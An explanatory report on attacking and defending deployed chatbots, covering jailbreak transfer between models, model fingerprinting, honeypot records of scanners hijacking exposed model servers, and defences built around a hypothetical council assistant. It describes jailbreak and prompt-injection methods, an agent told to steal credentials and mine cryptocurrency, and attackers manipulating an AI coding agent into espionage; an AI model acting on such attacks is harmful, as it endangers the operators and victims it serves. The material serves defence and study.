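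A jailbreak that works on one model is still far from certain to work on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) call this transfer inconsistent and unpredictable, and investigate what governs it. They ran 10,329 jailbreak texts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and compared every pair of models. They measured each pair's similarity by checking whether both models treated the same harmless requests as close in meaning. When two models were very similar, a text's strong success on one was a good guide to its success on the other. Among less similar pairs, transfer ranged from good to poor.

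### What two versions have to share

Developers may make a new version by training an existing model further or by training a new one from scratch. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

They used 25 collections of training text. For each collection they took three models that developers had trained from scratch on it, identical in design and differing only in their random starting point and the order of the text. They gave every model the same safety training twice, in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared which prompts succeeded:

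| What two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Chance that a reliable jailbreak on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the text | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A correlation of 1 would mean two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. A jailbreak is reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten.

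The differences were greater for an attacker with time to try only one method. The researchers used 91 jailbreak templates, each of which could be combined with many harmful requests. The best template for one model was also the best for another in 67 per cent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

If Halden made the third snapshot of Larch 3 by adjusting the second, most of the second's weaknesses would probably remain. If it trained the third from scratch, even on the same text, an attacker would have more testing to do. The attacker can't tell from the version names which of these Halden did.

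In the bottom row of the table, nearly 59 per cent of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models with no training run or text in common, because some jailbreaks work on almost any model. Knowing the exact lineage raised this to 75 per cent, an advantage but not a decisive one. However, all the models had the same basic design, and most had the same safety data, so unrelated commercial models may have less in common.

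These results also make NVIDIA's second question harder to answer. Jailbreaks in general affect every model, as NVIDIA argues, but the most effective ones differ from model to model, so users of a named model could learn something from an entry for it. The entry would be less useful for fixing the problem, since retraining might only change which jailbreaks work.

The largest models in the experiment were very small by current standards, with one billion parameters. The software used to classify the answers also counted many refusals as successful jailbreaks, so the measured success rates were too high. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, models from the same run still had more similar weaknesses than models from separate runs.

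### From a base model to its fine-tuned descendants

Many organisations take an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own material. An outsider may then be able to download the base model but not the version the chatbot runs. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *One Leak Away*, using eight small open-weight base models. They fine-tuned each in five ways, for tasks such as general instructions, mathematics and programming, and used 100 harmful requests to test whether jailbreaks developed on a base model would work on its fine-tuned versions.

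| What the attacker had | Method | Success by base model | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | An established one | 30–70% | 50% |
| Only the base model | The same established one | 9–40% | 22% |
| Only the base model | The researchers' own | 63–89% | 76% |
| No knowledge of the base | A version of the established one that isn't aimed at a particular base | 1–40% | 13% |

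Weaknesses pass from a base model to its descendants, but how many an attacker can use depends heavily on the attack method. With the established method, the average success rate fell by more than half when the attacker had no access to the fine-tuned model. Another method failed every time on the descendants of three Llama models, even when the attacker knew the base model. The best results come from a method that Tan and colleagues designed for this purpose and tested themselves.

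Knowing the base model did not always help. For one Llama 2 model, a method that wasn't aimed at a particular base model succeeded in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the established method aimed at the correct base model.

Cursor's Composer 2 is known to be built on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, so someone looking for Composer 2's weaknesses could have started with that model. But Cursor did most of the training itself, whereas Tan and colleagues did only ordinary task training on small models. Their success rates may therefore be a poor guide to a product like Composer 2.

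### Practising on another copy

Even if no weaknesses have been published, an attacker who knows the version can look for them by practising on a private copy of the model or on the developer's own service. Pasquini and colleagues stress this advantage. With a private copy, the attacker can also use the model's internal calculations to improve an attack, which a website visitor cannot do.

In Riverton's case, someone could use Halden's own service to test a thousand variations of an attack and discard the 990 that fail. Halden might notice, but the council would see only the few that the attacker then entered in its chat box.

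Park and colleagues' results show why the rented copy would not behave exactly like the council's assistant. An attacker could partly make up for this by guessing the system prompt. This may be easier than it sounds, because most of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered from live websites were small variations on standard templates. The filters and the leaflets are harder to reproduce. Practising on the copy therefore improves the odds of each attempt on the real service but does not guarantee that any will work.

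An attacker who can't identify the model, or can't get a copy, can train another model to imitate it, though this takes more work. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of models, using one model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests to train the other. Jailbreaks developed on the imitation then transferred better to the original. Sending that many requests to a council's assistant would be easy to notice.

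### What knowing the version is worth

An invented example shows when this advantage matters. Suppose a catalogue lists 20 model weaknesses, and 4 of them affect the version behind Riverton's assistant. Each of those 4 has a 50 per cent chance of being exploitable there, because of the council's system prompt and filters. The other 16 are never exploitable there. The council blocks a visitor after three attempts.

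An attacker who knows the version tries three of the four relevant weaknesses, and fails only if none of them works:

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The chance of success is 87.5 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the version picks three of the 20 at random, and some or all of them may be irrelevant. Write K for the number of relevant ones among the three, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Then:

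P(K = k) = C(4, k) × C(16, 3 − k) / C(20, 3)

There are 1,140 possible choices of three. Of these, 560 contain no relevant weakness, 480 contain one, 96 contain two and 4 contain three. Each relevant weakness halves the chance of failing, so the chance of success is:

1 − (560 + 480 × 0.5 + 96 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.125) / 1,140 ≈ 0.277

That is about 28 per cent, less than a third of the informed attacker's chance. The same calculation for other limits gives:

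| Attempts allowed | Version known | Version unknown | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 28% | 60 |
| 10 | 94% | 69% | 24 |
| 20 or more | 94% | 94% | 0 |

If the number of attempts is unlimited, the uninformed attacker tries everything in the catalogue. Either attacker then fails only if all four relevant weaknesses have stopped working, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Keeping the version secret therefore helps the council only if something limits the number of attempts, which is consistent with the IETF's view of web server banners.

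The figures depend on several assumptions, and some of them flatter secrecy:

- The uninformed attacker chooses at random. The transfer studies suggest a better strategy, which is to begin with attacks that beat the most robust models. If each of three such attacks had a 60 per cent chance of affecting Riverton's version, and still a 50 per cent chance of surviving the council's setup, the attacker would succeed 66 per cent of the time instead of 28.
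- The four weaknesses work or fail independently. One good filter might stop all of them. If they always worked or failed together, the chances with three attempts would be 50 per cent with the version known and 25 per cent without.
- The informed attacker has the right version. With the 84 per cent confidence that combining a classifier with an about page gave earlier, and a random result whenever the identification is wrong, the chance of success falls from 87.5 to 78 per cent.
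- Finding the version costs no attempts. That is true of reading a launch post. But if the council's filter counted odd questions as attempts, an attacker who needed LLMmap's eight questions would be blocked before finishing them.
- The block holds. An attacker who can come back under another identity has more than three attempts, and moves down the table.
- The catalogue is correct and complete, and one attempt is enough to test each weakness. In practice a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so some weaknesses would need several attempts, which makes a limit of three stricter than it looks.

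## Who is scanning for model versions, and what they do

The best evidence on whether attackers try to find out a chatbot's version comes from honeypots, decoy systems that security researchers put on the internet to record what strangers send them. A honeypot has no real users, so almost every request it receives comes from someone searching for systems of its kind.

The honeypots built for AI mostly imitate model servers, not chatbots. Some copy Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Others copy LiteLLM, a gateway that holds an organisation's access keys for several suppliers and forwards each request to one of them. These servers are normally meant to be private, but some organisations leave them open to the internet by mistake. Suppose the company that supplies Riverton's assistant set up a gateway for testing, gave it a key to Halden's service and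 forgot to require a password. Anyone who found the gateway could send questions to Larch at the company's expense without visiting the council's website.

### Eleven days of harmless questions

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran decoys that imitated Ollama and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these, all in the eleven days from 28 December. The scanners tried more than 73 model endpoints (URLs where a server accepts requests for a model), using both OpenAI's and Google's request formats. They asked for models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI. GreyNoise believes they were looking for badly configured gateways that would give them free use of paid services.

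The messages were harmless, probably to avoid triggering alerts. The most common was a bare greeting, sent 32,716 times, and the second most common asked how many states the US has. A longer message, which also asked for the date and the model's name, appeared 17,979 times, about a fifth of the messages that GreyNoise lists. Even the greeting could be informative, because a request in these formats specifies a model, and a sensible reply suggests that the server can supply it.

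About 2,000 messages contained a letter-counting puzzle. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter commentary on the data, explains that the puzzle had been popular on social media as a test of reasoning. The scanners may have used it to tell powerful, expensive models from weak ones.

GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional actor who was building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities, more than 200 in all, including React2Shell. In a second campaign in the same data, the operators used 62 addresses in 27 countries to try to make the decoys contact an outside machine, and confirmed each success with a service that security researchers commonly use. GreyNoise thinks they were probably researchers or bug hunters, who report flaws for a reward, although a burst of 1,688 sessions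 in 48 hours over Christmas suggested that they were pushing the limits of acceptable testing.

An address's history is good evidence of what someone once did from it, but a hosting company may since have rented the address to someone else. GreyNoise also argues that 80,000 requests represent an investment, but over eleven days that is about one every 12 seconds, which a single cheap computer can manage. The operation may have been much larger, since decoys record only the part of a scan that reaches them.

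### Reading the list instead of asking

Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, ran a more varied set of decoys from 22 February to 3 June 2026. They imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and two kinds of software for AI agents, on several companies' clouds. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains that this spread helps to distinguish scans of the whole internet from attacks on one target. The main counts were:

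| Kind of request | Requests | Source addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that a server was working, or of its software version | About 60,000 | 235 | About 255 |
| Reads of the server's list of models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 | About 31 |
| Prompts asking the model to name itself | 446 | 57 | About 8 |

Scanners therefore read the list about 70 times for each time they asked a model its name. Part of that gap comes from machines that read the same lists repeatedly. Counting addresses instead of requests reduces the ratio to about 18 to one.

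Model servers offer the list so that other programs can let their users choose a model. One request returns every name in a fixed format, and the server doesn't have to run a model. A scanner that can read the list has little reason to ask the model for its name, because that takes more computing and the free-text answer may contain the wrong name, as Pasquini and colleagues found.

Some scanners checked whether the listed models worked. One automated source sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of the eight models on an Ollama decoy. Another used 40 access keys to try 31 models on a LiteLLM decoy.

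Neither GreyNoise nor Zenity Labs mentions scanners using a trained classifier, the method that exceeds 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. A scanner's operator could run one later on saved replies without the decoy's owner knowing, but replies to greetings and simple factual questions would be poor input for it.

Riverton's assistant has no public list of models, so a scanner that requested one from the council's web server would get an error and move on. The nearest equivalents are the about page and the settings in the widget's code. Zenity Labs' figures suggest that outsiders will use a model label where one exists, but they don't show how many would make the effort to fingerprint a chatbot without one.

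### Servers that nobody set up as bait

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, publishes short diaries by specialists who watch attack traffic. In one, *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reported seeing the title question in honeypot logs. He thought the senders were looking for open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

Two weeks later, *Scanning for exposed Anthropic Models* (Ullrich, 2026) described a single address that had requested a list of Anthropic models from several SANS sensors. The requests used a well-known example key from software documentation, and Ullrich wasn't sure they could work anywhere. Anthropic doesn't release its models for download, so the scanner could at best have found someone's gateway to them.

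Some scans for AI target credentials and settings rather than model versions. Bruneau (2026), in the diary *Scanning for AI Models*, counted 52 probes from one address in about five weeks. Most of the files the scanner looked for would have held passwords, access keys or settings for AI tools.

A decoy may attract more attention than an ordinary server. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) instead examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran a few low-traffic sites and no AI. The host had received roughly 200 requests aimed at AI software, including some for lists of models. Many of the others, sent from 49 addresses, were attempts to find servers that connect a model to tools and databases. The scanners had evidently not checked first whether the host was likely to run a model. Riverton's web server probably receives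 such requests too, whatever the council says on its about page.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes what attackers do after they gain access. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents. Some intruders got into the LiteLLM gateways with the default access key, then told the model to output only its name. A gateway's owner can attach any label to a model, so asking the model was a way to check the label. Wiz concludes that the answer helped intruders decide whether to steal the gateway's keys, run their own work on it or look elsewhere.

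The "Feasible" label on MITRE's entry for discovering a model's family also looks out of date, because these observations show that attackers are already doing it, if crudely.

### What the scanners want

The most direct evidence is for theft of computing power. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used its decoys to run their own AI agents, two of them with tools for breaking into other systems. One operator read the decoy's list of models and then sent it 150 such tools. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports a similar case from a decoy run by the security company Symantec. An agent there had instructions to find new targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a hijacked model pays for this use, and the supplier's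 records link the activity to the owner instead of the attacker.

Other attackers sell the access. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a three-part chain, reconstructed from 35,000 attack sessions on decoys run by their company, Pillar Security. Bots find open servers. Usually two to eight hours later, a second group of machines tests which models are available and how good their answers are. A marketplace then resells access at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. The delay suggests that one group runs the whole chain but doesn't prove it, and Cohen and Fogel allow that the testers may just watch public scan results.

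The address block that they link to the marketplace includes one of GreyNoise's two scanners and the address in Ullrich's diary, so all three reports may describe the same operation. However, Ullrich identifies the address he reported as an exit from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so many unrelated people could have used it.

Google's investigators have found the same trade in real break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied the service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim.

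A model's name affects the price in this trade, so sellers have a reason to lie about it. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a SANS experiment in which strangers found a decoy, relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and listed it in directories of free services. A programmer's AI assistant later connected to it and sent it a real conversation.

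GreyNoise and Zenity Labs also suspect that scanners are preparing to exploit flaws. The past behaviour of the scanning addresses supports this, and nine of the ten busiest in Zenity Labs' data already had a bad reputation with security services. But flaws in Ollama or LiteLLM depend on which release of that software is running, not on the model behind it, so requests for a software version fit this explanation better than requests for a model's name.

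Attackers who tried prompt injections and jailbreaks in the cases recorded by Wiz and Symantec seem to have sent the same text to every target, as the IETF says attackers do with web servers, even though the model version should matter most to them. Wiz recorded attackers trying injections on four kinds of AI software. The injections were meant to make an agent contact an outside address, so that the attacker would know they had worked without seeing a reply. Wiz doesn't mention any attempt to identify the model first. The agent that Symantec captured carried a jailbreak for commercial models in general, and Markovic reports no sign that its makers had adapted it to a version. In the recorded attacks, attackers used the model's name mainly to judge what a server was worth.

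### Reconnaissance by AI agents

Scanning for a fixed list of files took little effort long before language models existed. AI agents reduce the effort needed for the work that follows, such as interpreting the results and choosing the next step.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, in what it called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. *Re: Anthropic Chinese Cyber-Attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of targets at about 30, including large technology companies and financial institutions, and says Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The number of targets shows how widely one group could spread its effort, but not how much of that effort went into reconnaissance.

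Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported that AI had made attackers more productive at reconnaissance in the last quarter of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a September case in which an intruder in one organisation's cloud assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents scanned for targets and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems and changing addresses without an operator.

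Agents may help more attackers learn the model version behind a chatbot like Riverton's, because they can read thousands of launch posts and about pages, which are too varied for a simple script. But agents can also keep trying attacks with little effort, so knowing the version could be less useful where nothing limits the number of attempts. None of the honeypots could measure either effect.

### What decoy servers miss

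GreyNoise, Zenity Labs, SANS, Wiz and Pillar Security report no case in which a published model name led to an attack on a public chatbot. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because their sensors were in the wrong place to detect them. Someone who read Riverton's launch post and practised on Halden's service would leave no trace in a honeypot's logs, and the council might not be able to tell from the few messages it received how the attacker had chosen them.

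The closest evidence concerns people using chatbots for free computing. Cohen and Fogel list customer support and sales chatbots with no login or limit on use among the systems that attackers exploit, but they don't say how many or suggest that a model's name played a part. Google's investigators mention people who got support chatbots to write code. They call this low-level theft, and say that the criminals who run up the large bills bypass the chatbot and target the model or its access keys.

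The honeypot counts don't measure the number of attackers, either. GreyNoise counts sessions and Zenity Labs counts requests, and one attacker may use hundreds of addresses. Observers also have to infer intent, since a criminal and a researcher can send the same greeting. Most of the companies that publish these figures also sell protection against the activity they describe. Stevens and Zenity Labs saw much the same kind of traffic, but Stevens concluded that the scanners wanted to use the models, while Zenity Labs suspected "a broader malicious campaign".

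## Hiding the version, and defences that work when it is known

Most of the scanners in the honeypot records read a label or requested one. An organisation can easily remove such labels from its chatbot, but disguising how the model writes, which tools such as LLMmap analyse, is much harder. Hiding the version therefore works best against the outsiders who make the least effort. The organisation also has to limit what other outsiders can do once they know the version.

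### Removing the labels

If Riverton council wanted to hide that its assistant runs on Larch, it could take five measures:

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the model's name off the launch post and about page | Lookups by people, search engines and AI agents | Staff have to answer individual enquiries about the model | Archived copies, news reports, the supplier's publicity, procurement records |
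| Strip model names, comments and source maps from what the browser receives | Reading the version in the page or its traffic | Developers can't diagnose a fault from the browser alone | The address of the widget's script, often with a release number |
| Send every model call through the council's own server, under a neutral name | Seeing the supplier's address, the access key or the model's name | A server to maintain, and a private list of what each neutral name means | The wording and timing of the answers |
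| Replace the supplier's error messages with a general one | Learning from a fault who the supplier is | A resident's screenshot no longer tells support staff what went wrong | The times of failures, which may match an outage that the supplier has announced |
| Instruct the chatbot not to name its model | Direct questions, most of the time | Some unhelpful refusals | Occasional slips, and the wording of the refusal |

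The council can avoid most of the extra debugging work by keeping a record of what it withholds. Its server could give each reply a random reference number and show the number to the resident if something fails. Support staff would then use the number to find the model snapshot, the system prompt version and the supplier's original error message in an internal log. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems in use, recommends logging the model version and the prompt version with each request, partly because this makes faults easier to trace.

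A model's name hides its version only if the name contains no version details and doesn't change with each new snapshot. Cursor's identifier for Composer 2 revealed the base model and apparently also a date and a training step. If Riverton called its model "assistant-1" and increased the number with every new snapshot, an outsider could match the dates of the changes to Halden's release list.

The size and timing of encrypted traffic can also reveal the model to someone on the network path, such as an internet provider, who can't read the answer. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models 100 times and recorded only the size, direction and time of each packet of data. From these records, a classifier identified the right model 97.7 per cent of the time on average,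 compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

That was a laboratory test on models that the researchers ran themselves, and the observer had labelled recordings of every candidate. The models ranged from about 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, so differences in speed probably made them easier to tell apart. Riverton's second filter holds each reply until it has checked the whole text, which should remove much of the pattern on the resident's side. Someone watching the connection between the council's server and Halden might still see it.

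### Declining to name the model, and naming a false one

Models don't always follow instructions in the system prompt. *RealityTest* (2026) measured a related behaviour, how often text and speech models disclose that they are AI. When given only a role to play, the best-performing models disclosed it in 52 to 78 per cent of interactions. An explicit instruction never to say so cut this to between 3 and 27 per cent. An instruction not to name the model might work better or worse, but an operator should expect it to fail sometimes. The instruction should cover only the model's name, because a chatbot that denied being AI could break the EU's disclosure rule.

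The wording of a refusal can help identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models declined to discuss their design with a phrase no other model in the study used. Riverton would do better to supply its own wording, such as "I'm an AI system run by Riverton council. I can't tell you which model I use, but the council's web team can answer questions about the service." It should also leave "Larch" out of the system prompt, since a visitor may get the model to repeat its instructions.

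A second check on the server could scan each reply for the names of models and their developers. This would catch accidental disclosures, but it would also block harmless answers. A Riverton resident who asked about a notice to fell the parks department's larch trees might get a refusal.

Naming a false model goes further than declining to answer. Pasquini and colleagues call it a simple countermeasure. Its one advantage is that an attacker who believes the name and has three attempts may waste them all on weaknesses that Larch doesn't have. But an attacker who uses a classifier will probably notice that the result contradicts the name, and one who starts with attacks that beat the most robust models doesn't need the name.

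People with honest reasons to ask are the most likely to believe a false model name. A journalist investigating a wrong answer would test the wrong model, and a resident asking which company processes her questions would get a false answer from a public body. If the chatbot declines to name the model, both can still ask the council.

An operator can also fake a model's identity through the style of its answers. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting text so that classifiers attribute it to a model of the writer's choice. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An operator could use either method to mislead attackers, but a dishonest reseller could use them to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. Riverton therefore can't rely on fingerprinting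 alone to check that its supplier is providing Larch.

### Altering the answers that identify a model

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether an operator can defeat LLMmap by changing what the chatbot sends back. They gave the defender an advantage by assuming that it knows which questions the tool asks. Even then, a list of forbidden questions is a poor defence, because the attacker can reword them or choose others of the same kind. The researchers therefore had the defender examine the model's answers and look for two signs:

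- the name of a model or developer, even in part, which suggests that someone has asked the chatbot what it is
- a stock phrase of refusal, which suggests that someone has made a request that safety training blocks.

They chose these because these two kinds of question were the most useful to LLMmap and the easiest to detect reliably. When the defender found either sign, it replaced the answer with either the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that" or an answer to the same question from a model picked at random from the 42 in the study.

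Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, so it was wrong more often than right. The fixed sentence only removed evidence for the right model. The random model worked better because it also gave LLMmap evidence for a wrong one.

The researchers then had the attacker replace the two kinds of question with others that the defender wasn't looking for, and accuracy returned to roughly its original level. A defender could watch for the new kinds too, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that these include questions on disputed moral and scientific subjects, which a useful assistant should answer.

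Finally, the researchers replaced the specialised questions with everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. They drew three sets of 30 prompts at random from a public collection of 52,000 and retrained LLMmap on the answers. It still reached 90 per cent accuracy, though it needed more prompts than with its own questions, which reach about 90 per cent after three. An attacker can draw a new set each time, so the defender has no fixed pattern to detect. The researchers conclude that operators probably can't hide a model's identity fully while keeping the model useful.

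That conclusion is well supported for a general assistant. Riverton's assistant is narrower and might decline to find synonyms because the task is unrelated to council business. But AdaptPrint, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids that obstacle by generating questions within the chatbot's field.

Both replacements would also make the council's service worse. A refusal from Larch might explain what the assistant can't do and direct a distressed resident to a helpline, and the fixed sentence would remove that. Passing the question to a random model could be more dangerous, because another model, perhaps with weaker safety training, might carry out a request that Larch had refused.

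### Rewriting every answer

Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tried a broader defence in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*. A second language model rewords the first one's answers before the visitor sees them. The researchers gave the second model written instructions to disguise the source while keeping the meaning, rather than training it for the task, and compared seven versions of the instructions.

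They used nine small open-weight models, running LLMmap 20 times on each. Without the filter it was right in 178 of 180 runs. With the filter, the results depended on the instructions:

| | Right model identified | Average similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99% | 1 |
| Most effective instructions | 24% | 0.956 |
| Least effective instructions | 47% | 0.968 |

For individual models, accuracy under the filter ranged from 5 to 45 per cent. The similarity score compares the meanings of two texts as an embedding model represents them, and 1 means that they are the same. Kurian and colleagues ranked the instructions by giving equal weight to similarity and to misidentification:

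score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − LLMmap's accuracy)

The most effective instructions scored 0.5 × 0.956 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.244) ≈ 0.856.

The similarity score of 0.956 is an average over whole answers, so it is a poor measure of whether single facts are preserved. A reply that moved Riverton's garden waste collection from Tuesday to Thursday could still score very high. The researchers acknowledge that the filter often loses the exact wording, which they think doesn't harm the user's experience. But exact wording matters a great deal for a council that gives out deadlines and fees. The filter also adds a second model call to each answer, which makes answers slower and more expensive. The researchers tried adding a third model to judge the rewritten text, but dropped it because it was slow, inconsistent and little more informative than the similarity score.

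With the most effective instructions, LLMmap also identified the rewriting model in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers changed that model at random between runs, but a council would probably use only one and so give outsiders a second model to look up. The researchers also warn that repeated testing weakens the defence. If each test had a 24 per cent chance of naming the chatbot's model correctly, 20 tests would produce the right name about five times on average, and that name might well be the most frequent.

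Kurian and colleagues do not report testing their filter against a classifier retrained on rewritten answers, which an attacker would obviously try next. LLMmap recovered easily from the other defence, so the reported figures are probably the best that a filter of this kind could achieve. In one set of instructions, they also told the rewriting model to replace the details it removed with plausible but misleading ones, which amounts to naming a false model.

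### Whether hiding a version reduces attacks

These experiments measured whether an outsider could still identify a model. Operators also want to know whether hiding the version leads to fewer attacks, and the closest evidence comes from web servers.

Companies that host many websites on shared machines often hid their software versions, but they also often neglected patching. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of 442,684 domains at 1,259 such companies, found that 66 per cent of administration panels hid their version. It also found that 87 per cent of the web servers and 70 per cent of the panels it detected were running unpatched software. The figures don't show whether the hidden panels were the unpatched ones.

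For *A comparative study of attacks against Corporate IIS and Apache Web Servers*, a paper for a professional certificate, Wright (2011) set up two decoy servers that imitated a credit union's website from February to December 2010. One ran Windows and the other Linux, and their pages were identical apart from the banner. He concluded that attackers tended to avoid Linux, which implies that some of them notice what a server runs.

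In another phase, Wright made both servers display the same invented product name. Comparing that phase with the earlier one is a weak test of whether hiding works, because the volume of attacks on the internet might have changed between the two. Attackers could also still tell the two operating systems apart by their network traffic.

In *Hacking is not random*, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore used a method from epidemiology. They compared hacked web servers with a random sample of about 200,000 others to find which characteristics were more common among the hacked ones. They proposed hiding the version as one protective factor. In such a comparison, any link between hiding and fewer break-ins would be hard to interpret, because administrators who hide their versions may also be more careful in other ways.

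Vasek and colleagues also found that servers with outdated software were less likely to have been hacked than those with current software, which suggests that attackers don't simply look for the version with the most known holes. They suggest this is because more sites run the current releases, so an attack on one of those releases has more potential victims. If criminals choose chatbots in the same way, a widely used model would attract more attention than an obscure one, whether or not an operator named it. However, the data are from 2011 to 2013 and concern websites that criminals hijacked in bulk.

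None of this shows that hiding a chatbot's version reduces attacks, though a small benefit remains possible. The Riverton calculation showed that secrecy can help only if something limits the number of attempts, so that limit has to be in place first.

### Keeping track of versions and patching them

An outsider who knows a version looks for a weakness that has not been fixed. The operator can fix some weaknesses first, but only if it knows what it is running. An inventory for Riverton would list each of the assistant's seven parts with its current version, its supplier, the date of the last change and the person responsible. For the model, it should record both the alias "Larch 3" and the snapshot, which the council's server can copy from Halden's replies.

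The inventory saves time when a flaw like React2Shell becomes public, though it doesn't block attacks by itself. A council with one could check at once whether its website used an affected package, instead of first having to ask the widget company and the web team.

Patching blocks the attack at the point where the attacker tries a published flaw. Vasek and colleagues offer some evidence that it is worthwhile even after a break-in. Owners later updated the software on fewer than 5 per cent of the hacked WordPress sites in their study, but attackers broke into those sites again only about half as often as into the others. Owners who updated may also have cleaned up their sites more thoroughly, so patching may not explain the whole difference.

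The council can't patch Larch, but it can decide when to change versions. If Halden lets customers choose a fixed snapshot instead of the alias, the council can test a new one before residents use it. But it would then have to move to newer snapshots itself to get Halden's improvements. Tests should use the whole assistant, with its system prompt, filters and leaflets, because Park and colleagues found that the system prompt alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. They should cover ordinary questions as well as known attacks, since a new snapshot could resist every injection and still give the wrong fee for a parking permit.

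Each attack also needs many runs. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that a clean result can reasonably be hiding:

- After 30 runs without a success, p could still be about 9.5 per cent.
- After 300 runs, it could be about 1 per cent.

An attack that works 9.5 per cent of the time has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Thirty clean runs therefore give little reassurance, even to a council that blocks visitors after three attempts.

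Model retirement dates belong in the same inventory. If an operator misses one, its chatbot stops working and it has a reason to switch to an untested model that day. Tracking the dates prevents this, provided staff get them from the company that hosts their copy of the model.

### Limiting attempts and noticing probes

A message limit slows an attacker who is trying one input after another. OWASP recommends it mainly for this reason, and only partly to protect the service from overload. The limit should apply to each user where possible. Riverton's visitors don't log in, so the council would have to apply it to each browser session or internet address instead. Everyone in the public library may share one address, so a strict limit could block all of them because of one person.

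OWASP therefore also advises a limit on total use. Suppose residents normally send the assistant 200 messages an hour, and the council allows 20 per address. An attacker with 50 addresses could send 1,000 messages in an hour without exceeding the limit per address, but the total would rise to 1,200, six times the usual traffic. A warning to staff when the total reaches 600 would catch this. The council should base the threshold on its own records and raise it in the week it sends out tax bills.

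Limiting how many questions a user can ask does little to stop them identifying the model. Kurian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the best three questions from a pool of 50. With those three, they identified the model correctly 94 per cent of the time across nine models, compared with 82 per cent for three questions picked at random. Any limit strict enough to prevent this would make the assistant useless to residents.

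The limits matter more for what comes afterwards, but OWASP notes that limiting access and volume is less useful if the attacker can carry out the attack on the same model or a similar one elsewhere. Someone who knew Riverton's version could do this on Halden's own service.

An alert on attempts to identify the model can give staff some warning before an attack. A single question about the model is a poor trigger because many residents ask out of curiosity. If the assistant had 10,000 conversations a month and 2 per cent included such a question, staff would get 200 alerts, nearly all false. If 1 per cent of conversations also contained text that switched between languages, and the two were unrelated, an alert that required both would produce about two false alarms a month.

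LLMmap's standard questions include several of these kinds and would probably set off a combined alert, but an attacker who used everyday prompts or questions about parking permits would not. The council should avoid blocking people automatically, since some residents routinely write in two languages. It would be better to tighten the message limit for the flagged session and have someone read the conversation.

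### Locking the model server and limiting what the chatbot can do

Authentication, which requires anyone who connects to prove their identity, interrupts the theft of computing power that the honeypots recorded. It also hides the gateway's list of models from strangers. Riverton's supplier would need to keep the gateway off the public internet where possible, replace any default access key, and set a spending limit with Halden in case a key leaks.

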